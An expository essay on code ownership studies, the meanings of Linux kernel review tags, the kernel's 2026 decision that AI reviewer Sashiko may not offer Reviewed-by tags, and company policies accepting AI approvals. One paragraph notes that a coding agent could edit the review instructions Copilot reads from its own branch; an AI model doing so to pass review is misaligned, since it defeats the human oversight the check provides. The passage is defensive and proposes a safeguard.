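Research on ownership and software quality began with a different kind of owner, defined by who had changed the code. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7 at Microsoft. For each component, meaning a compiled file such as a program or driver, they counted the contributors and classed each as "minor" if they had made less than 5% of the changes and "major" otherwise. They defined the component's ownership as the share of changes made by its most active contributor.

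If five engineers made 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1 of a component's 100 changes, its ownership is 70%, and it has three major contributors and two minor ones. Bird and colleagues compared these measures with faults found before release and failures afterwards, and ran regressions that also included ordinary measures such as size and complexity. Components with many minor contributors were more likely to have defects. When the researchers left minor contributors out of a model that predicted defects from contributions, its predictions became much worse.

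Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, found a relationship between ownership and quality in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but its strength was related to how each was developed. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, confirmed the relationship for directories and single files in four Microsoft products. They were partly responding to a study of open-source software that had found no effect for single files. They objected that the study had kept the 5% threshold even though a file has far fewer contributors than a Windows component, and they used 50% instead. About three quarters of the directories their model flagged had needed at least one bug fix, and the model found 60% of all such directories.

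Greiler and colleagues warn that correlation does not imply causation. Difficult code may have more bugs and also need more engineers to fix them. The results also don't show that requiring an owner's approval prevents defects, because the measures only count people who changed the code. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, criticised earlier measures for relying solely on authorship. Coding agents make the measures even harder to interpret. If an engineer submits an agent's edits under their own name, they count as a strong owner even if they know little of the code.

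The owners named in CODEOWNERS files are often not the people these studies would have identified. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub and found a CODEOWNERS file in only 675. Of the 645 valid files, 40% had a single rule, and 64% contained the catch-all pattern `*`. About 79% of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. The paper suggests that many such owners have a governing role and review more code than they write. A manual check of ten of these owners found one who had made 340 commits and reviewed 127 pull requests between 2022 and 2024, and three who had made no commits and neither opened nor reviewed a pull request.

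Owners often played no visible part in changes to their files. Lulla and colleagues looked at 120 projects with at least ten relevant pull requests that involved an individually named owner. In the median project, an owner had approved 41% of them, and 15 projects reached 90%. Across the whole dataset, owners reviewed, approved or merged 19% of pull requests. This figure is too low because the researchers couldn't see who belonged to the teams that own many of the files. They also couldn't tell which projects required an owner's approval, so a missing approval doesn't mean anyone broke a rule.

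Adopting the file shifted work towards the named owners. In the following year, their share of human review activity rose from 20% to 25%, and their share of approvals and merges from 29% to 36%. Human review activity per pull request hardly changed, which suggests that the file mostly changed who reviewed. The data end in October 2024, before coding agents were opening many pull requests.

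## What do the Linux kernel's review tags certify?

GitHub records the same approval whether an owner studied every line of a change or merely agreed that it belonged in their directory. Linux kernel developers record such acts separately and have written a definition for each.

Linux kernel developers review changes by email. An author sends a change, called a patch, to a public mailing list, takes comments from anyone who replies, and sends a revised version. A satisfied reviewer replies with a tag, a line such as "Reviewed-by: Name". The author or a maintainer copies the tag into the commit message, the permanent description of the change. The maintainer of that part of the kernel then accepts the change and passes it up, perhaps through other maintainers, to Linus Torvalds, who makes the final decision.

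*Submitting patches*, a guide for contributors in the Linux kernel documentation, defines the tags. The documentation's log lists twelve edits to the guide between January 2025 and late May 2026, most of them about tags, so someone who gave a tag in 2019 may have been following different wording from today's.

### Signed-off-by and the Developer Certificate of Origin

Developers add a Signed-off-by line when they send a change or pass one on. With it they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement about where the code came from. At least one of these must be true:

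- The signer wrote all or part of the change and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence that applies to the file.
- The signer built the change on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence, and that licence allows them to submit the modified work.
- Someone who had already certified the change gave it to the signer directly, and the signer has not modified it.

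The signer also accepts that the contribution is public and that the project may keep a record of it, including the signer's personal details, indefinitely.

The certificate concerns the right to submit code and has no clause about quality, so a programmer can truthfully sign off on code that crashes. The sign-off would be false if the code belonged to an employer who hadn't agreed to release it, however good the code was. Signers must use a known identity, but Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, adds the line for them when they run `git commit -s`. The line is therefore weak evidence that the signer thought about the certificate at the time.

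Sign-offs also record the route a change took. The documentation asks for them in order, starting with the main author and continuing with the people who handled the change on its way to Torvalds. In June 2025, a developer sent a change he had written, and another developer had since signed, to the team that maintains older kernel releases. Miguel Ojeda (2025), a kernel developer, replied that in the author's place he would have signed it again at the bottom, because sign-offs are a "list", not a "set". The author's name belonged there twice because he had both written the change and later sent it on.

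A maintainer's sign-off thus shows that they took the change in and sent it on. We can infer that they wanted it merged, but not how closely they looked at it.

Maintainers sometimes have to adjust a change slightly to fit their own copy of the code. They can then no longer certify that they passed it on unmodified, though they can certify it as a modified version of licensed work. The adjustment also raises a question of courtesy, because the author's name now appears above code the author didn't write. The kernel's advice on modifying patches is to add an optional line between the two sign-offs describing the alteration, so as not to make the submitter "endorse your bugs". A sign-off that concerned only licences couldn't endorse a bug, so kernel developers evidently also treat signing off as endorsing the code, although the certificate itself doesn't include such an endorsement.

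### Reviewed-by

The meaning of Reviewed-by goes back to October 2007, when Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a draft text for discussion (Corbet (2007), *Reviewer's statement of oversight*). One idea was that the tag should mean a maintainer or other "important" person had looked at the change in depth. Dreier (2007), in *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, replied that anyone should be able to give the tag. Dreier wrote that a tag's weight might depend on who gave it, but that the project shouldn't try to formalise that.

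The current guide reflects Dreier's view. Any interested reviewer who has done the work may offer the tag. Since May 2026, the reviewer must also be a person with a known identity. By offering the tag, the reviewer makes a four-clause statement that differs only slightly from Corbet's draft.

A Reviewed-by tag certifies that the reviewer has carried out a technical review to judge whether the change is appropriate and ready for the main kernel. The kernel's guide doesn't define a technical review. Google tells reviewers to look at every line they are assigned, but the kernel's statement sets no such minimum, and a reviewer can make it without compiling or running the code.

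A Reviewed-by tag certifies that the reviewer has sent the submitter any problems, concerns or questions and is satisfied with the response. The response doesn't have to be a code change, since the submitter may have persuaded the reviewer that there was no problem. The engineer at Bashi AI who approved two pull requests "with one precondition" could not truthfully have offered a Reviewed-by until the fix arrived. Google's reviewers, by contrast, may give an LGTM while comments are still open.

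The reviewer believes that the change is, "at this time", a worthwhile modification and free of known issues that would argue against including it. The word "known" matters because a reviewer can't be expected to disclose a fault they didn't find. There may still be things to improve, much as at Google, where a reviewer can approve imperfect code that makes the codebase better. Corbet's draft used "addition" instead of "modification", but "addition" would have poorly described changes that remove code.

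The reviewer believes the change is sound but does not guarantee that it will achieve its stated purpose or work properly in any given situation, unless they have explicitly said so elsewhere. A kernel reviewer probably couldn't promise more, since the code will run on machines they have never seen.

Because of the no-warranty clause, a Reviewed-by is more guarded than an LGTM at Google, where the first reviewer claims that the code does what its author says. But a kernel reviewer also gives the opinion that the change improves the kernel, a judgement that falls partly to the owner at Google.

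Suppose a reviewer had given the payment company's retry change a Reviewed-by on these terms. Their statement would be true if the possibility of a double charge never occurred to them. It would also be true if they asked about double charges and accepted the submitter's answer that the bank recognises repeated requests, even if that answer later proved wrong. It would be false if they noticed the problem and kept quiet, or if they never carried out a technical review. So the engineer who traces the fault a year later can't conclude from the bug alone that the reviewer made a false statement.

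The statement imposes no duty after the merge, though some kernel developers think the tag carries one. Steven Rostedt, a maintainer, wrote that adding it "comes with responsibilities" and that he spends time helping to fix bugs found in changes he has reviewed (Rostedt (2025), in *Clarify that signers may use their discretion on tags*). A participant in the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements* (2026) called the tag a "binding responsibility" for the change, on the grounds that many of the developers' tools copy the people named in Reviewed-by lines on later messages about the code.

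This arrangement would help the engineer with the double charge, because the question would reach the reviewer more or less automatically. But the reviewer wouldn't be obliged to answer the email, and Rostedt was describing his own practice. A reviewer who did nothing about a later bug would disappoint some colleagues but wouldn't violate the written statement.

### Acked-by

Acked-by ("acknowledged by") records that someone accepts a change. That person is usually a maintainer of the affected code who neither helped write the change nor forwarded it. Others with an interest in the code, such as its original author or a major user of the feature, may also give the tag.

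Whoever merges a change will sometimes convert a reply of "yep, looks good to me" into an Acked-by, though according to the guide it is better to ask for an explicit one. The guide doesn't provide for converting such a reply into a Reviewed-by, which reviewers must offer themselves, fully aware of the statement it stands for. The colleague's "LGTM" on the retry change would therefore count at most as an Acked-by, the weaker of the two tags.

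The guide is not quite consistent about how closely someone must look at a patch before giving an Acked-by. One sentence describes the tag as a record that the person has "at least reviewed the patch". Another passage explains that a maintainer may not have reviewed the change as thoroughly as for a Reviewed-by, and that a key user may not have done a technical review at all. Ojeda proposed that passage in January 2025 because people sometimes misunderstood the tag, and left the older sentence unchanged. The safest reading is that the person looked at enough of the change to decide to accept it. A key user may have looked only at the general approach or at how the feature appears to its users.

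An Acked-by may also cover only part of a change. When one maintainer acknowledges a change that touches several subsystems, the tag usually applies only to that maintainer's code. Since January 2025 the guide has suggested adding a short note after the name to clarify the tag's meaning, as in "# As primary user". Ojeda (2025) writes in *Clarify Acked-by and introduce "# Suffix"* that maintainers were already using such notes to mark the part they were acknowledging.

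The kernel's note is on the same line as the tag and enters the permanent history with it, unlike the comment that limits a partial LGTM at Google. The note is optional, though, and when it is missing, the guide refers puzzled readers to the original discussion in the mailing-list archive.

In purpose, a maintainer's Acked-by resembles the `/approve` command in Kubernetes.

### Tested-by

A Tested-by line means that the named person tested the change successfully "in some environment". It shows maintainers that some testing took place, credits the tester, and helps maintainers find people who could test later changes. Finding testers matters for a kernel because only a few developers may own the device that a driver controls.

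The definition of Tested-by doesn't specify which tests the person ran, on what hardware or for how long. Testers may put these details in their emails, but the tag alone could mean a week of heavy use or one successful start-up. The tag also doesn't imply that the tester read the code. Someone who can't program can install the changed kernel, find that their sound card works again, and honestly offer a Tested-by.

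A change without a Tested-by tag may still have been tested. Vlastimil Babka, quoted in *Clarify that in English "reviewer" is a person* (Brown, 2026), pointed out that developers don't add the tag every time one of the kernel's test robots checks a change and finds no bugs.

### When the change changes

Gerrit and GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when someone edits the change, but in the kernel the author decides whether to keep it. According to the kernel documentation, authors should carry Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags over to the next version, but remove them if the change has altered so much that they may no longer apply.

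Krzysztof Kozlowski, a kernel developer, wrote this rule in October 2020. In his first version, any change could put the tags in doubt (Kozlowski (2020)). Within six days he had narrowed it to substantial changes. Under the first wording, a patch author who corrected a spelling mistake in a comment might have felt obliged to discard a careful review. The narrower wording avoids that, but it leaves the patch author, who has the most to gain from keeping the tags, to judge what is substantial.

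Mark Brown, another kernel developer, wrote that earlier testing and review no longer hold if a patch, "or possibly even" the code around it, has changed substantially (Brown (2025), in the discussion of signers' discretion). His view is stricter than Gerrit's default, which keeps a review vote when only the surrounding code has changed.

An author who removes a tag should normally explain why in the notes sent with the new version. The rule at first mentioned only Tested-by and Reviewed-by, and some developers took it literally. Kozlowski (2025), in *Clarify that removal of Acks needs explanation too*, extended it to Acked-by. He called Acked-by a weaker form of review and expected authors to remove it only rarely. That expectation seems reasonable, since a maintainer who accepted the general approach has probably not changed their mind because of a small change to the code.

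Kozlowski had to apply his own rule in May 2026, when he proposed the wording that limits Reviewed-by to people. His second version added the words "with known identity", which another developer had suggested. In *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, Kozlowski (2026) kept the tags from the first version, explaining that he considered the addition to be within the spirit of that version and that nobody had objected. The message carried two Reviewed-by and three Acked-by lines, as well as Cc lines for Torvalds and others. Torvalds's Cc line did not indicate approval, because a Cc line shows only that someone had the opportunity to comment.

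His explanation was honest and easy to find on the mailing list, but it isn't in the kernel's permanent history. Authors put such notes below a marker line, and Git discards them when a maintainer applies the change. Someone who reads only the commit message will see the five tags but can't tell that they predate part of the text. Notes about tags that an author removed are lost in the same way.

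### Who gave the tag?

Anyone may offer a Reviewed-by tag, but maintainers don't treat all such tags alike. According to the guide, a tag from a reviewer known to understand the subject and review thoroughly will normally improve a change's chances of being accepted.

Rostedt said in 2025 that he leaves out a Reviewed-by from a stranger who sends it without comments, because it is "meaningless" to him. If the stranger has found a problem that required another version, he adds their tag to that version and will probably accept later tags from them without comments, "up to a point". If he finds an obvious bug in a change that someone has tagged, he ignores that reviewer in future. A developer in the 2015 discussion *Recruitment (Reviewers, Testers, Maintainers, Hobbyists)* used much the same test, treating a bare tag as worthless from an unknown person but as a sign, from a trusted colleague,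 that the colleague had looked and found nothing wrong.

The comments are evidence for the tag, and a reviewer's past comments can substitute for current ones. Maintainers need some way to judge a Reviewed-by tag because it takes almost no effort to type. Corbet remarked that some people seem to make a game of getting as many tags into the kernel as they can.

Maintainers can misjudge reviewers. Neal Gompa, a contributor, complained that maintainers had silently ignored or removed his Reviewed-by tags because they didn't believe he had done a technical review, although he said he had (Gompa (2025), in *Clarify difference between Acked-by and Reviewed-by*). He thought the person who offered the tag should decide whether it applied. Corbet, whose remark about games was a reply to Gompa, doubted that anyone had a right to insert a tag into somebody else's change. Theodore Ts'o, a long-standing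 maintainer, said that some reviewers do more harm than good and that he didn't want rules that forced him to reward them (Ts'o (2025), in the same debate).

Gompa has a point about accuracy, because the tag describes what the reviewer did, and the reviewer knows that better than the maintainer does. But if maintainers had to accept every tag, they would have to record some that nobody had reason to believe. The project sided with maintainers in January 2025, adopting a sentence proposed by Ojeda that lets submitters and maintainers use their discretion in applying tags. Ojeda told Gompa that this described existing practice and that the public archive would still show a reviewer's work.

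The commit message can therefore understate how much review a change received. Maintainers reject some tags, and others arrive too late to be included. Rostedt mentioned several that reached him after he had asked Torvalds to take the change, when he could no longer edit the message himself.

The commit message can also overstate the review a change received. In March 2025 Benno Lossin noticed a Reviewed-by with his name on a change that he didn't recall reviewing, and he couldn't find the tag in the mailing-list archive (Lossin (2025), in *rust: hrtimer: add maintainer entry*). The change's author, Andreas Hindborg, confirmed that he had added the tag between the eighth and ninth versions, and mentioned trouble with a tool that had collected too many tags. The guide requires explicit permission before anyone adds another person's Reviewed-by, Acked-by or Tested-by, but a tag is only a line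 of text and no software checks that permission. This tag was caught because Lossin happened to read the message. A GitHub approval has to come from the approver's account, although an agent may be using that account, as at Bashi AI.

### Five tags, read line by line

Here is an invented commit message for a change to a tape drive's driver, the part of the kernel that controls the drive. The change is similar to the one the payment company's agent made for card charges.

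```
extape: resend a write when the drive does not answer

Some drives are slow to answer after waking from sleep.
Resend the write up to three times before reporting an error.

Signed-off-by: Ana Petrov
Tested-by: Ben Osei
Reviewed-by: Chen Li
Acked-by: Dana Roth # power management part
Signed-off-by: Emil Novak
```

If the first sign-off on a patch is `Signed-off-by: Ana Petrov`, Ana is the main author and certifies that she has the right to submit the code. She may well have tested it, but the tag doesn't establish that.

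`Tested-by: Ben Osei` means that Ben ran the changed kernel successfully at least once. We don't know which drive he used or whether it went to sleep, so the new code may not have run during his test.

The line *Reviewed-by: Chen Li* means that Chen carried out a technical review, was satisfied with Ana's answers to any questions, and knew of no serious reason to keep the change out. Of the five lines, this is the strongest evidence about the code. But Chen may have reviewed an earlier version, and Ana may have kept the tag because she considered her later edits minor.

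The tag *Acked-by: Dana Roth # power management part* means that Dana accepts the lines that deal with sleeping and waking. The tag doesn't cover the resending code, and she may have looked at her own part fairly quickly.

The line `Signed-off-by: Emil Novak` means that Emil received the change and passed it on towards Torvalds. He presumably thought it fit to merge, but the line certifies only the change's origin. It doesn't show whether he altered anything, because maintainers who alter a change should add a line explaining what they did but don't have to.

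Suppose a drive stores the data but its reply gets lost. The driver sends the write again, and the tape ends up with two copies of the record. All five lines can be true of a change with this bug. Ben may have tested the change without losing a reply. Chen may not have thought of a lost reply, or may have asked about it and accepted Ana's assurance that drives ignore repeated writes.

Five people's names appear on this change, but only Chen states that they did a technical review of all of it. A developer who later finds duplicate records would do best to search the mailing-list archive for Chen's exchange with Ana. If the two discussed lost answers, the archive will show what Ana said about them, which the payment company's engineer can't learn from "LGTM".

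### The tags and the four claims

The kernel's definitions separate reading, testing and acceptance more clearly than an approval button does, but none of the tags makes all four claims.

| Tag | I read it | I understood it | I vouch that it is correct | I accept responsibility for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | Left out | Left out | Left out | Stated only for the right to submit the code |
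| Reviewed-by | Implied by "technical review" | Implied by "technical review" | Stated as an opinion that the change is sound, without a guarantee | Left out, though some developers expect help with later bugs |
| Acked-by | Implied in part, and perhaps for one part of the change only | Left out | Left out: the person accepts the change | Implied at most by the person's role, when a maintainer of the affected code gives it |
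| Tested-by | Left out | Left out | Stated for the tests that the person ran, in one environment | Left out |

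## Can an automated reviewer give an approval?

In the invented tape-drive change, everyone who gave a tag was a person. The kernel's guide didn't explicitly require this until May 2026, when an AI review service began offering Reviewed-by tags. Kernel developers decided that the service shouldn't offer them. By then, several software companies had decided to merge some of their changes with only an AI approval.

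### Sashiko's first tags

Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced the service, Sashiko, in March 2026. It reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Gushchin (2026) explains in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model examines each patch in several stages, from different angles. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the open-source code. At first, developers could read the reviews only on a website. Gushchin later added emails for any kernel subsystem whose maintainers wanted them.

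By 15 May, Sashiko was also emailing a Reviewed-by tag when it found nothing wrong. Gushchin wanted maintainers to learn of a clean result without checking the website, and he thought the tag was the most obvious way to tell them.

Krzysztof Kozlowski objected the next morning, in the thread *Stop false review statements*. He argued mainly from the guide's wording. The statement behind the tag is in the first person, the guide calls it a "statement of opinion", and only a "reviewer" may offer it. Kozlowski held that a tool can't state anything or have an opinion, and that in English a reviewer is a person. He also thought Sashiko's reviews were poor, but called that a less important reason.

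Guenter Roeck, who had agreed to receive Sashiko's emails for the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, replied that he could find no such rule. The project had a policy on contributions made with AI, but he knew of none on AI reviews, and until someone wrote one he would ignore Kozlowski's objection in the code he maintained. Roeck had seen Sashiko find many real bugs, some in patches that people had already tagged as reviewed, and he trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

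Roeck's experience doesn't answer Kozlowski's objection, which would apply even to a tool that never missed a bug. But the wording supports the objection less strongly than Kozlowski claimed. Corbet (2026), who wrote the text, said that automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar" at the time, so the wording doesn't reflect a view about them. He added that he and everyone who agreed to the text had human reviewers in mind, and that extending it to bots seemed a stretch.

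### Why it might matter who gives the tag

Other arguments concerned how developers use a Reviewed-by tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) called the tag a "binding responsibility" because tools send later messages about the code to the people it names. If one of the addresses belongs to a bot, a developer with a question may never get an answer. Fixing the address or the tools would still leave the project with nobody who remembered why the change had seemed acceptable.

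Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, pointed out that maintainers could decide how far to trust an AI reviewer, as they already do with people. But he saw a reason to tolerate weak reviews from beginners, who improve with practice. Bots produce far more reviews and don't learn from the replies.

Pinchart acknowledged that developers can improve the tools and train better models. Gushchin measured Sashiko's detection rate, in per cent, as rising from the low 30s to the low 50s within a couple of months, and few beginners improve that fast. But that progress came from better models and instructions, so a maintainer who explains a mistake to Sashiko can't expect it to do better next time.

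Jani Nikula, who works on the kernel's graphics code, said that people earn trust through their record as reviewers, but the quality of a review from "Sashiko" depends on the model and computing behind it, and its operators can change both. Nikula often found its questions good, but a clean result was harder to use. A maintainer can check a reported bug but can't tell from "LGTM" alone how rigorous a review was. Kozlowski gave the example of a one-line patch that had Sashiko's tag but still wasn't good enough for the maintainer.

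Babka (2026) argued that review means agreeing with the larger design and with making the change in the first place, as well as finding no bugs. An AI reviewer can assess a design, and Sashiko's website lists architecture among the things it checks. But agreeing to a design means helping decide what the kernel should contain, and kernel developers had not given Sashiko a say in that.

Gushchin paused the tags less than eight hours after Kozlowski's first message. He had pointed out that the kernel has credited tools in Reported-by tags for years. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, agreed with Ryabitsev that automated tools shouldn't add tags like Reviewed-by. Elsewhere in the thread, he noted that a Reported-by tag records a problem a tool found. Gushchin accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion to announce clean results in an ordinary sentence with a link, which the project's software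 wouldn't mistake for a tag.

### The amendment of 25 May

Kozlowski proposed changing the guide the same day he complained. The old sentence allowed any interested reviewer "who has done the work" to offer a Reviewed-by. His first version added "and is a person" because, he argued, making a statement requires "some sort of conscious mind".

In his second version, four days later, Kozlowski dropped the point about consciousness and argued instead that tools cannot take responsibility for a review. This argument was better because developers can agree on who will answer for a review without agreeing on what consciousness is. Corbet (2026) accepted the second version on 25 May, and the guide now allows a Reviewed-by from any interested reviewer "who has done the work and is a person with known identity".

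The amendment restricts who may offer the tag but doesn't limit the help they may use. Babka supported it on the understanding that the tag is for people, "whether they use a tool or not". A developer may therefore run Sashiko on a patch, study its report and offer a Reviewed-by under their own name. The developer must still have "done the work", but the guide doesn't specify how much of it a tool may do.

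Some developers wanted a separate tag for automated reviews. Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, who contributes to Sashiko, suggested "AI-analysed-by", and Corbet suggested "Scanned-by". Kozlowski responded to the first suggestion by saying that the project doesn't record every run of its other checking tools, and that he would learn nothing from such a line a year later. Theodore Ts'o noted that even a "Scanned-by" line naming the model would leave out what the scan had found, and he preferred a link to the review or its discussion. The amendment did not add a new tag.

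The kernel project does not let an AI service certify patches, but maintainers can still use its reviews. The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, agreed to have Sashiko's reviews sent to their whole mailing list. According to Ts'o, Sashiko sometimes raised old or unimportant problems, and its suggested fixes were weaker than its criticism, but it found problems that people who knew the code very well had missed.

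### How accurate is Sashiko?

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that kernel developers had traced to earlier changes, which they name in a "Fixes" line. He announced that Sashiko found 53% of the bugs; the figure on its website is 53.6%. Both figures come from the project itself and apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, which makes the result impressive but doesn't show that Sashiko is better than people at finding bugs. The test didn't include the bugs that reviewers catch before a merge, so nobody knows how many of those Sashiko would have missed. On the other hand, Gushchin says that many of the 1,000 would be very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, so even an ideal reviewer would score below 100%.

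The test doesn't cover false alarms, which Gushchin considered much harder to measure. He checked reviews by hand and judged that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many trivial points. In the May thread, Kozlowski estimated that 80–90% of its findings were false, while Roeck estimated that 80–90% were true.

Neither published a count. Both may have been roughly right about the patches they saw, since Gushchin had said that Sashiko had good instructions for only some subsystems. Danilo Krummrich, another maintainer, found its reviews of C code better than its reviews of code in Rust, a newer language in the kernel.

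The number of false findings also affects what a clean result means. Suppose 10 of 100 patches contain a serious bug, Sashiko finds half of these bugs, and it reports at most one problem per patch. The table compares a low and a high rate of false findings, close to the rates Roeck and Kozlowski estimated.

| | One finding in ten is false | Nine findings in ten are false |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy patches with a finding | 5 | 5 |
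| Sound patches with a finding | About 1 | 45 |
| Patches with a clean result | About 94 | 50 |
| Buggy patches among those with a clean result | 5, or about 5% | 5, or 10% |

At the low rate, a clean result lowers the chance that a patch has a serious bug from 10% to about 5%. At the high rate, the chance stays at 10%, so the maintainer learns nothing from it. A tag sent only after a clean result would therefore have been useful evidence in Roeck's part of the kernel and perhaps worthless in Kozlowski's.

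### Does GitHub count an AI approval?

GitHub counts an automated reviewer's approval if an administrator allows it. According to GitHub's documentation in July 2026, its AI reviewer, Copilot, always left a Comment review, which didn't count towards a project's required approvals. On 1 September, GitHub announced the new option in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). When the option is enabled, Copilot's approval meets the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's current instructions.

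The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval. With the option off, Copilot still assesses whether a pull request is ready to approve, but its assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements.

A Copilot approval couldn't meet the kernel's definition of a Reviewed-by even without the new rule about persons, because a kernel reviewer certifies that they are satisfied with the submitter's response to their comments. Copilot can't see replies to its comments, though it can review the revised code if someone asks.

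The author of a change can also influence how Copilot reviews it. Copilot reads a project's written review instructions, such as which parts of the code need close attention, from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them, but it also means that a coding agent could edit the instructions for its own review. CODEOWNERS doesn't have this problem because GitHub reads it from the branch that will receive the change. A project that allows Copilot to approve changes would be safer excluding the instruction files from the paths it may approve, so that a person has to review any edits to them.

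Anthropic offers a similar option for its own model, Claude. In *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. The software reads the policy from the project's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

### Companies where an AI approval is enough

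Companies didn't need Copilot to automate approvals, because GitHub already accepted them from bots the companies had built. In June 2026, Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, described a bot that reviews every pull request and can be the only reviewer of a low-risk one. North (2026) explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* that Rewind was merging about forty pull requests a day, and that a typo fix competed for a senior engineer's attention with a change to the barrier between customers' data.

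Rewind's bot consists of more than a dozen AI reviewers, each checking one aspect of a change, such as its security, its tests or how easily the team could undo it. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to their findings and decides whether the bot may approve. An auditor can therefore look up the rules behind an approval. Changes to authentication, permissions, secrets, encryption or the approval rules themselves always go to a person, as do changes of more than about 10,000 lines. Engineers also checked each codebase and listed other sensitive paths. Anyone can request a human reviewer by posting a comment.

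At Rewind, the bot approves changes but doesn't merge them. If an agent wrote the change, a person must merge it and becomes the engineer accountable for it. The bot's approval is therefore only a judgement about the code and permission to proceed.

The early results were good but covered only two weeks, and the bot's verdicts had no effect during the first week. The bot judged about 40% of pull requests fit for approval without a human reviewer. When a person also reviewed a change the bot had approved, the person agreed about 99% of the time, and Rewind had traced no reverts (merged changes that a team later undoes) or incidents to the bot's approvals. North calls these figures directional and notes that many of the changes were one-line updates to internal libraries. Reviewers could also see the bot's verdicts, which may have raised the rate of agreement.

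A client of Atomic Object, a software consultancy, adopted a broader policy with fewer formal exclusions. A developer on the client's team writes in Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* that a change now needs only an AI approval. The team agreed that people would still review "model and API changes", which presumably means changes to how the software structures its data and how other programs connect to it. Mistakes in these changes are the hardest to reverse. For other non-trivial changes to the program's logic, the change's author decides whether to wait for a person to review it.

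Supporters on the team expected to ship changes faster. Others feared that requirements would go unchecked, because reviewers used to run the code to confirm that it did what the team wanted. The developer also worried that everyone would learn less about the system. The team's automated tests had gaps and sometimes failed for no good reason, though the team planned to improve them. The policy was less than a week old, so there were no results yet.

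Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, doesn't let authors decide whether their own changes need a person, since they would be tempted to call them low-risk. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists the company's criteria. An AI approval is enough for a change of fewer than 1,000 lines that leaves alone:

- database migrations, which alter how a database stores its data;
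- "protobuf" files, which define the format of messages between programs;
- infrastructure and build settings;
- authentication and permissions;
- audit logging and monitoring.

The reviewing agent can still send a change to a person if it notices a problem. Ona also treats switching to another AI model as a major policy change, which a senior manager must approve. This partly addresses Nikula's concern about Sashiko, because the model behind an approval can't change unless someone decides to change it. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but gives no figures for faults or reverts.

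### What an AI approval claims at Vercel

At Vercel, an automatic approval means that a change seemed safe enough to merge without human review. It may not involve a judgement that the code is correct. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes an AI model that labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high-risk and need human review. An agent approves the low-risk changes, which Phamous and colleagues describe as having skipped review.

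They distinguish agreeing on what to build from verifying that it works, and believe that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification. Babka made much the same distinction to explain why a Reviewed-by should come from a person. The two positions are compatible if few of Vercel's low-risk changes involve design decisions, which is plausible for documentation and styling.

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review at Vercel had to be reverted, compared with two of 513 that people reviewed. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the groups may have differed. The result is still reasonable evidence that skipping review did little harm for low-risk changes, but it isn't evidence about riskier ones. Human review at Vercel was also a poor baseline, because before the policy people had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment.

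Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports that its AI reviewer approves more than 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. *AI is approving our pull requests* gives a revert rate of 0.53% for server code written by AI and 5.39% for server code written by people. These rates compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it, and agents may have had easier tasks. The AI reviewer doesn't approve changes that are too large, complex or broad. Intercom requires whoever ships a change to watch it in use, and that person remains accountable for it.

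Suppose the payment company's retry change, which has 600 lines and spans three directories, includes no database migration. It would have received quite different treatment under these policies.

| Policy | Could an AI approval be enough for the retry change? |
|---|---|
| Atomic Object's client | Yes, if the author chose not to wait for a person and the change left the model and API alone |
| Ona | Yes, if the reviewing agent noticed no problem |
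| Rewind | Only if the engineers who listed the sensitive paths had left out the payment code, and the AI reviewers found nothing serious |
| Intercom | Only if the AI reviewer didn't consider the change too large, complex or broad |
| Vercel | No, because changes to payments need a person |

Under Ona's policy, the reviewing agent might be the only reviewer with a chance to notice that the code creates a new identifier for each attempt. A person would still have to merge the change, but the policy doesn't require them to review it first.

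## What does the person who submits an agent's change certify?

If an AI approval is enough to merge the retry change, the engineer who submits it may be the only person who looks at the code before it merges. Even a human approver depends on the submitter for things the diff doesn't show, such as what the engineer asked the agent to do and whether anyone ran the result. Reviewers used to take much of this on trust, because the submitter had usually written the code. The Linux kernel project has written down what it expects of people who submit code they didn't write.

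### The submitter's duties in the kernel

*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that the submitter has the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

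These duties go well beyond the certificate. A submitter who signs off on an agent's code without reading it breaks the project's rules, but the sign-off may still be true. In 2025, Steven Rostedt suggested that the project close this gap by documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*).

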